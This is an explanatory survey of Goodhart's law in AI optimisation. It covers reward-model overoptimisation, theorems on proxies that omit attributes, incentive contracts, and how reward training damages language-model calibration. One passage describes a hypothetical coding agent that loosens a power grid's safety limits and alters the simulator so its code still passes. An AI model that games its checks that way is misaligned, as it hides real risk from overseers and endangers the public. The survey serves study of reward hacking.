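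A proxy's error need not be random. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the data come from a randomised trial and the true outcome depends only on the treatment, with no noise. The fitted model has the wrong shape but is accurate on average and for almost every treatment, though not for the one that optimisation picks. For that treatment, the model predicts an outcome comparable to the best possible one, but the real outcome is zero.

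Feedback can have a similar effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose test measure underestimated how much past recommendations would change a user's taste. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal across 100,000 candidate settings. The setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best setting for the goal scored 56,539. They present this toy simulation as a warning, not as evidence of how often such failures occur.

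### Do real reward models fail at the top?

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. For random strings of text, the smaller model's scores looked light-tailed, but the larger model's were less clear. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and they don't show whether the errors depend on the goal.

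Gui and colleagues measured the relationship directly, using answers that automatic checks had marked right or wrong. Let Q(u) be the average goal value of answers at quantile u of the score, where u = 1 is the top. The winner's average goal value is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) shifts towards the highest scores, so the weighted average of Q can fall only if Q itself falls somewhere. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. A fault in the top 1% has little effect until N approaches 100, and ordinary tests of reward models can miss it because they average over all answers.

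They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score did at least as well as the average answer. All six failures were in code generation. One model did best at N = 2 and then lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by N = 32. For three others, any selection reduced accuracy, by up to 17 points. One of the three was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the same family as the larger model whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. In these tests, the overall accuracy of a model's rankings was a good predictor of failure, but the spread of its top scores was a poor one.

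Failures were thus rare but severe, at least for N up to 32. A curve that rises up to N = 32 may still fall by N = 1,000. In one simulation with a mildly heavy tail, the average was still rising at N = 512, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from similar theorems in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong Goodhart effects are the plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The finite-sample results support their second claim, since the data may show no sign of a failure that occurs at larger N. Their first claim is much harder to support, because the theorems predict good outcomes for some errors and bad ones for others, and most of the combinations that Gui and colleagues tested showed no failure.

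### Sequential decisions

An agent that makes a series of decisions can suffer a Goodhart effect even when the reward contains no random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The possible lists of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more of that reward the further it lies in that direction.

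Suppose a tutor has one hour to divide between drills and explanations. A full hour of drills adds 2 points to the exam mark and 1 to understanding, while a full hour of explanations adds 1 point to the mark and 2 to understanding. The exam mark is the proxy and understanding is the true objective. The tutor starts with an empty hour and follows the gradient of the mark, which at first means adding two minutes of drills for each minute of explanations. Both objectives rise until the hour is full, with 40 minutes of drills, 20 minutes of explanations and understanding at 1.33. From there, the tutor can raise the mark only by replacing explanations with drills, and understanding falls to 1 by the time drills fill the hour.

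The limit of a full hour corresponds to a face of the solid. Away from the faces, optimising the proxy also improves the true reward as long as the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. Each further face changes the direction again, so the risk grows with optimisation.

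Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second, random reward in varying proportions. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. That percentage depends on the environments and proxies they chose, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in real systems. The result still shows that the effect is common but not universal, even when nobody designs the proxy to fail.

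The geometry also provides a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The proxy's slope is the amount of proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved, and its steepest possible value is the length of the proxy's direction vector. The rule is to stop when

slope < sin(θ) × steepest possible slope.

Once the slope drops below this limit, at least one true reward consistent with the angle would fall if optimisation continued. For the tutor, the angle is 37 degrees, so sin(θ) is 0.6. The steepest slope is 2.24, so the limit is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. The slope stays at 2.24 until the hour is full and then drops to 0.71, so the rule stops the tutor when the hour is full, which is exactly the right point.

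The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even though most of the others would still rise. It also needs a reliable limit on the angle. If the real angle exceeds that limit, the true reward may fall as much as it would without the rule.

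### Measuring overoptimisation

The standard measurement of this effect in language models comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, to stand in for the true objective. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used these choices to train and check proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

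The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold reward followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it fades. Under the formula for best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

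Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell less under optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Enlarging the language model itself from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaked. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

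Independent bell-curve errors cannot explain this fall. With such errors, each extra point of proxy reward raises the expected gold reward by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)), which is always positive. Gao and colleagues suspect that the main cause is that optimised answers differ from those the proxy was trained on, though they did not isolate this cause. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Their experiment leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want, which could make the real fall larger.

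The pattern also appears in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard.

### How much can more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. Their model, which resembles that of Marklund and colleagues, has a large set of possible responses whose gold rewards follow independent bell curves with standard deviation σ. Each response has probability p of being a possible answer to a given prompt. Someone compares M pairs of responses without knowing which prompt will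 come. A policy then picks an answer, using the results of the comparisons, and its KL divergence from a policy that knows nothing about the rewards is at most K nats. Its average gain in gold reward over that uninformed policy satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof combines two limits, one of which comes from the cap on KL divergence. An uninformed policy picks an answer whose reward follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Raising the mean of that distribution by a requires a KL divergence of at least a²/(2σ²) nats, so a policy allowed K nats can gain at most σ√(2K).

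The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are possible answers to the prompt. Even with their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than pick the best of them, and the best of k draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log k) above the mean.

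Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and one response in 1,000 suits a given prompt. The data then limit the gain to 3.6σ, and a policy needs at least 6.4 nats to reach it. A budget of 8 nats would allow 4σ if the data supported it, but here the extra 1.6 nats don't increase the gain.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. They pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals their full ranking. The policy then chooses the highest-ranked suitable response from a random subset small enough to stay within the KL budget. For large K and M, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit. This also holds when raters make mistakes that follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the share of comparisons a response wins then reliably indicates its rank.

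They tested the predicted effect of data using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they applied best-of-N selection to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward at any N. They then fitted a + b × f(M) to the results from ten dataset sizes. The table shows the share of variance that each formula explained for the smallest proxy, trained on error-free labels.

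| Formula for the effect of M comparisons | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they support √log M over log M much less strongly. √log M fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels had no mistakes, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-N with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, without training a policy.

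The experiment has other limits as a test of the theory. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The effect of more comparisons is therefore mixed with that of more varied prompts. The formula also fitted well even though its assumption that gold rewards follow bell curves did not hold exactly in the four prompts the researchers examined. Nor does the theorem explain why the gold reward falls after its peak. It limits the best possible gain, and the ideal proxy in the proof estimates the gold reward correctly on average, so optimising that proxy harder never does harm in the model.

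Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns from more data. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises √log M by 17%, but going from 300,000 to 3 million raises it by only about 9%. Doubling its value at 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion, comparisons. Under plain log M, the step from 300,000 to 3 million would raise the leading term by 18%. The two formulas fit almost equally well, but the choice between them matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to pay for more data. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward to find the best N for each proxy. A developer who has only the proxy would not know the best N, and would probably gain less from the same data.

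## When does leaving something out of the proxy do harm?

Leaving part of the goal out of the proxy does harm when raising the proxy takes too much away from that part. Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy can ruin a search. A proxy that measures one part of the goal perfectly can also ruin it if the other parts need the same time, money or attention.

Suppose someone has ten hours to divide between two tasks, and the true value of the work is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only the first task.

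| Hours on first task | Hours on second task | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving from 2 hours on the first task and 8 on the second to 5 on each raises the true value from 4.24 to 4.47. Moving the remaining 5 hours to the first task then cuts the true value to 3.16, although the proxy rises throughout. The last hour moved adds only 0.16 to the first task's value and subtracts 1 from the second's.

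### Why unmentioned attributes fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this problem. A person values several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are too limited to have a lot of everything, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

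Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final. Under the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, a score can omit a difference that matters. The omission alone does not push an attribute down, but competition for resources does.

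Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The true value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of their levels cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the total can at first rise to 20, with all four at 5. But if no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. In their own simulation, the total eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

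The first theorem does not show that the final state is bad, because the unmentioned attributes might matter very little. The second theorem gives a condition under which the damage has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of true value, however low, the states that are at least that good and that the resources allow form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or takes the true value below that level. The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if maximising any incomplete proxy would push the true value down to any chosen level, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

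The compactness condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it. The condition follows if value and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, and if an extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed positive amount.

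In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, the harm done by leaving beauty out of the proxy depends on how low beauty can fall. The true value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, the proxy is happiness alone, and resources limit the two to combinations with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both at 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If beauty cannot fall below zero, maximising the proxy gives 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, for a total of 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises to only 4.32 and the total falls to −5.68. Lowering the limit thus loses ten units of beauty for a gain of 0.07 units of happiness, and lowering it further would lose still more beauty for even smaller gains.

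### When the easy improvements have already been made

These theorems describe what happens when optimisation runs to the end. John Wentworth's essay *Constructing Goodhart* explains why harm may begin much earlier in practice. It uses the story of Soviet nail factories that met targets for the number of nails by producing huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the nails' number, size and strength. The nail count is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to install, because in this example extra machines affect only the number. It is a bad proxy for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould produces more nails but makes each one smaller.

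Even then, maximising the number of nails would risk little harm at first if the factory's mould were chosen at random. The mould is as likely to be too big as too small, and if it is too big, shrinking it produces more nails of a better size. But real factories rarely start from a random point. Everyone agrees to a change that improves one thing and harms nothing else, so Wentworth expects most organisations to have made such changes already. They are then at a Pareto optimum, where nobody can improve one attribute without making another worse.

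From there, any rise in the proxy must lower at least one other objective. Wentworth writes that it will harm all the others, but Pareto optimality doesn't imply that. The true value may still rise for a while. For example, a factory of perfectionists that makes too few nails would benefit from a push for quantity. Harm begins when the push goes past the best balance, as it does after 5 and 5 in the ten-hour example.

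The argument also explains why people come to trust such proxies. An organisation with idle resources faces no trade-offs, like the tutor who had not yet filled the hour with drills and explanations, so its data from that time may not show any.

The weak point is the claim that people have already found the easy improvements. This is plausible for attributes that someone in the organisation tracks and defends, as a quality department does for the strength of nails, but less plausible for attributes that nobody measures, because nobody would have noticed a way to improve them without harming anything else. New technology can also allow new improvements that harm nothing.

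### Does compactness pick out the right cases?

Neth, a philosopher, accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong test for when a proxy fails. In one way it is too weak, because it can hold even when maximising the proxy does no harm. The happiness and beauty example satisfies it, yet maximising the proxy raises the total from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2 and neither can fall below zero. The theorem shows only that there would be a loss if beauty could fall far enough.

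The condition is too strong in another way, because no true value with a lower limit can satisfy it. Neth uses an S-shaped function to convert the same totals to a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking of states stays the same and the proxy leads to the same poor result, but compactness no longer holds. A test for harm should not depend on which numbers are used to represent the same preferences.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

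- Minimal Balance: in every best possible state, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lowest level.
- Actual Balance: some unmentioned attribute is above its lowest level now, and every possible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the present one.

Given the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy misses the best state, and Actual Balance implies that maximising it leads to a worse state than doing nothing. The table applies all three conditions to Neth's examples, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero. In the last row, the resources allow x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y.

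| Example | Compactness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance | Effect of maximising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and beauty both start at 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total falls from 6 to 4.25 |
| Both start at 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Total rises from 4 to 4.25 |
| Both start at 3, scale from 0 to 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Value falls from 0.998 to 0.986 |
| The proxy covers the more valuable attribute | No | No | No | Value reaches its maximum, 10 |

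Only Actual Balance holds in exactly the cases where maximising the proxy makes things worse than they were, except that it can fail in some harmful cases when the proxy omits several attributes. Suppose ten hours are initially split among three tasks as 0.5, 0.5 and 9, and the proxy counts only the first task. The true value starts at 4.41, and maximising the proxy cuts it to 3.16. Yet Actual Balance fails, because dropping one of the omitted tasks and dividing the ten hours equally between the other two would give 4.47. Harm is guaranteed under the weaker condition that the present state is better than every state in which all the omitted attributes are at their lowest levels.

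Neth also measures the loss. In the ten-hour example with two tasks, someone who maximises the proxy ends up 1.31 below the best division of time and 1.08 below the starting division of 2 and 8 hours. It would therefore be worth giving up as much as 1.31 to find out the true value and maximise that instead. These figures compare only end points, and Neth stresses that the model cannot be used to predict how soon the harm arrives.

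### Mentioning everything with the wrong weights

Adding attributes to the proxy does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that optimising some proxy of this kind will bring the true value down to a given level if and only if some Pareto optimum is no better than that level. For example, a restaurant's AI system might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet still buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction completely.

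In the ten-hour example, a proxy that gives the first task twice the weight of the second leads to 8 hours on the first and 2 on the second. The true value is then 4.24, no better than at the starting point. A proxy that gives the first task ten times the weight leads to 9.9 hours and 0.1 hours, with a true value of 3.46. So a small weight on the second task prevents only a small part of the loss.

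Cross and colleagues say they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Optimising a proxy that rises with every attribute also guarantees a result close to a Pareto optimum. That result may be a bad compromise between the attributes, but it will waste little.

### Paying people for the part that employers can measure

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Performance pay affects how these workers divide their attention among tasks as well as how hard they work. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

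In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's models, a builder renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the owner wants it divided between punctuality and detail. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all their effort into punctuality, so the best contract of the kind they consider contains no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is why such bonuses are rare in home renovation but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality.

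Most cases are less extreme. If a teacher is indifferent to risk, the best bonus for each unit of measured teaching is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ is the value of a little more measured teaching, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured teaching. The C terms describe how the teacher's effort on one makes the other harder or easier, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured teaching that each extra unit of measured teaching displaces. Suppose both kinds are worth 1 per unit. The best bonus is 0.5 if an extra unit of measured teaching displaces half a unit of unmeasured teaching, and zero if it displaces a full unit. If an extra unit of measured teaching instead adds half a unit of unmeasured teaching, the best bonus is 1.5.

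A fixed wage works in these models because people do some unmeasured work without extra pay, whereas the machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does none. Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their model covers the cases in between, where a share λ of the system's motivation comes from the evaluation and the rest from the designer's real goal. They prove that if the evaluation leaves out some aspect of quality, a system with limited resources does worse by the designer's standards than it could, for any λ between 0 and 1.

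Wang and Huang's theorem implies that some loss is inevitable in their model, but the loss may be very small. In the ten-hour example, suppose the evaluation gives the first task its correct weight and ignores the second. If λ is 0.1, the system spends 5.5 hours on the first task and 4.5 on the second, and loses about 0.1% of the best possible value. The loss is 5% if λ is 0.5, and 23% if λ is 0.9.

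Wang and Huang also expect omissions to multiply as AI agents get more tools, because any two tools may interact badly. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 100 tools make 4,950, so evaluators whose budgets grow only in proportion to the number of tools will check a shrinking share of interactions. The harm depends on whether the unchecked interactions compete for resources with what the evaluators check.

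### When is an omission harmless?

An omission can be harmless if the omitted attribute rises along with the proxy. Suppose each hour on the first task also does the work of half an hour on the second. Spending all ten hours on the first task then gives a true value of 5.40, the best possible result, so maximising the proxy does no harm. A weaker connection may not be enough. If each hour on the first task does only a tenth of an hour's work on the second, the true value falls from 4.28, with two hours on the first task and eight on the second, to 4.16 with all ten on the first. Wang and Huang argue that imperfect connections of this kind reduce the distortion without eliminating it, but the imperfect connection in the half-hour example does eliminate it.

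*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports an experiment in India in which pupils at schools that paid teachers bonuses for test results did better on conceptual questions as well as mechanical ones, and also did better in subjects that carried no bonus. In Texarkana, by contrast, contractors with a similar incentive taught the answers to the test. The effect of a proxy on what it omits therefore depends partly on how people raise their scores. If the easiest way is to teach better in general, the omitted subjects may benefit too.

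Leaving something out of the proxy also does no harm while there are unused resources to draw on. Suppose the person with ten hours spends only 2 on each task and wastes the other 6. Putting the 6 idle hours into the first task raises the true value from 2.83 to 4.24 and takes nothing from the second. Moving the second task's 2 hours to the first as well lowers the true value to 3.16, which is still above the original 2.83.

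Finally, leaving something out of the proxy may do no harm if the optimiser cannot affect it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay fixed, a designer can choose a proxy for the remaining ones that equals the true value, so every gain in the proxy is a real gain. The nail factory's choice of how many machines to install is an example. Neth agrees that a lack of control can prevent failure but thinks it unwise to rely on this. A more capable system can usually affect more things, so a previously harmless omission may become harmful as capability increases.

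### Neglect and destruction

Even a harmful omission may do little damage if people can reverse its effects. Suppose the ten hours are available every week, and a manager notices after four weeks that all of them have gone to the first task. If the manager can return to five hours on each task, the total loss is 4 × 1.31, or about 5.2. If the neglect has made the second task permanently impossible, the best remaining choice is to spend every hour on the first, and the loss of 1.31 recurs every week, adding up to about 68 over a year.

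Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not distinguish temporary losses from permanent ones, because their model allows a return from any possible state to any other. They do distinguish efficient machines, which shift resources, from destructive ones, which destroy them. A destructive machine could reduce an unmentioned attribute enormously for a tiny gain in the proxy. If its owner has to plan for the worst case, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. An efficient machine lowers an unmentioned attribute only to put the freed resources to use. But that can still do permanent damage, for example if a factory saves money by not oiling its equipment until it seizes up.

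Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss this kind of omission in piece rates, which can lead workers to misuse or neglect shared equipment. Employers can rarely include the change in an asset's value in a bonus because it is hard to measure. If the employer owns the asset, the best contract in their model is a fixed wage, while an independent contractor who owns it can safely have strong incentives to produce, because any damage is the contractor's own loss. Fast-food chains fit this pattern. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no performance pay.

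An AI system does not bear such losses as an owner does. Marklund and colleagues imagine a very capable coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing power cuts and passing safety simulations. Most power cuts happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and protective equipment shuts down. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The number of power cuts falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows, and the utility may not discover what the reward left out until the blackout happens.

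## What do language models lose when they are trained on rewards?

Training on rewards usually makes a language model more accurate at the tasks it trains on. It can also make the model's stated confidence useless, its answers more alike and its rarer solutions harder to find. These changes don't prove that the model has lost the information, which may be missing only from the answers it usually gives.

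### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores nothing. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined graded answers this way. Developers often use the same rule as a training reward.

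If a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability p of being correct scores p − L(1 − p) on average. Abstaining always scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, that means answering only above 75% confidence. The table shows the average score for answering.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
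|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model can benefit from a penalty rule only if it can tell its good answers from its doubtful ones, just as the doctor had to tell the two patients apart once needless treatment became the worse error. Suppose half its answers are 90% likely to be right and half are 60% likely, but training has left the model unable to tell them apart. Every answer then looks 75% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the model averages zero whether it answers or abstains.

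Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves that merging beliefs in this way never improves a decision if the decision-maker uses probabilities correctly. He also shows that if building the costs of errors into training makes extra information less valuable to the learner, it causes such merging, while training on probabilities and applying the costs afterwards avoids it. Some costs don't meet this condition, and the model may then learn more when they are built in. Building the costs in can also be better for people who find probabilities too hard to use.

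### Does reward training damage calibration?

A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, encourages calibration because it uses log loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model gave its likelier answers too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss. OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after.

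Even a calibrated model makes things up. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Some false answers therefore arise before reward training, but reward training can remove the signs of uncertainty that came with them.

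Damani, Puri and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) using Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on two paragraphs of text. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They gave one version a point for each right answer, and gave another the same reward plus one for accurate confidence.

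Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The last column gives the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.50 means stated confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Test and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
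| HotpotQA, no reward training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, confidence also rewarded | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, no reward training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets, right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, confidence also rewarded | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward seems to have stated nearly full confidence every time. Its calibration error fell on HotpotQA, but apparently only because it got more answers right. A model that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer and was right 63% of the time would also have a calibration error of 0.37 and a ranking score of 0.50. The results on the other datasets fit the same pattern, since a model that was always 100% sure and was right 53.9% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.461.

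The model wasn't much better before reward training. Judging by its figures, its stated confidence averaged about 93% on both tests. A pretrained model can thus have well-calibrated next-word probabilities and still be badly overconfident when asked to state its confidence as a percentage. In this experiment, reward training removed a signal that was already weak.

### Is the uncertainty still inside the model?

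Damani and colleagues also looked for the missing information inside the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence was useless for ranking answers, but the probability it gave to the words of its answer ranked right answers above wrong ones 72% of the time, slightly better than the stated confidence of the model with the extra reward. These probabilities were far too high on average, with a calibration error of 0.36. A linear probe on the model's final layer ranked answers correctly only 55% of the time, so anyone relying on the probe would have wrongly concluded that the information was nearly gone.

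For models trained on mathematics, the ranking of the two methods reversed, with the probe scoring 0.65 on mathematical problems and the answer's probability scoring 0.52. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model usually settles on its answer while it reasons, so the probability is high by the time it writes the answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound. On unfamiliar datasets, neither method scored above 0.60. At least some information about uncertainty survives training, but nobody has found a single method that recovers it consistently.

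Changing the instructions can also bring it out. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 short factual questions to four models that were at or near the frontier in late 2025. They deducted 1 point for each error, first without mentioning the scoring in the prompt and then with the rule stated there.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
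|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored higher when they knew the rule, and they abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. They could therefore use some information about their own uncertainty that their ordinary answers did not show. But they used it so poorly that, with penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

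The same researchers tried a simple check in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With the rule unstated, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions. It also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

The successful reward in Damani and colleagues' experiment combines correctness with the Brier score. If v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

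v − (q − v)².

An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.40 on average if the model states 100% confidence, 0.45 if it states 50%, and 0.49 if it states 70%. In general, a model that states the true probability p that its answer is right earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

With some proper scoring rules, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than an honest one. If log loss replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with even odds of being correct earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded scoring rule, suitably weighted, avoids this problem.

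Averaging over exams with different penalties gives the same reward. Suppose an exam gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, where t is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A model that answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t scores qv + (1 − q²)/2 on average. Doubling this and dropping the constant gives 2qv − q², the formula above. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the reward by averaging over thresholds in the same way. Training on this reward therefore prepares a model for every penalty.

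*SanSi* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can calibrate a model as well as ordinary supervised training can. Its reward subtracts the probability the model gave to its chosen option, which penalises confident errors more than hesitant ones. Over three runs, calibration error averaged 0.076, compared with 0.093 for supervised training, and was lower in every run. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. *RL-ARC* (2026) also adds a Brier term, but takes confidence from the reasoning as well as from the final answer.

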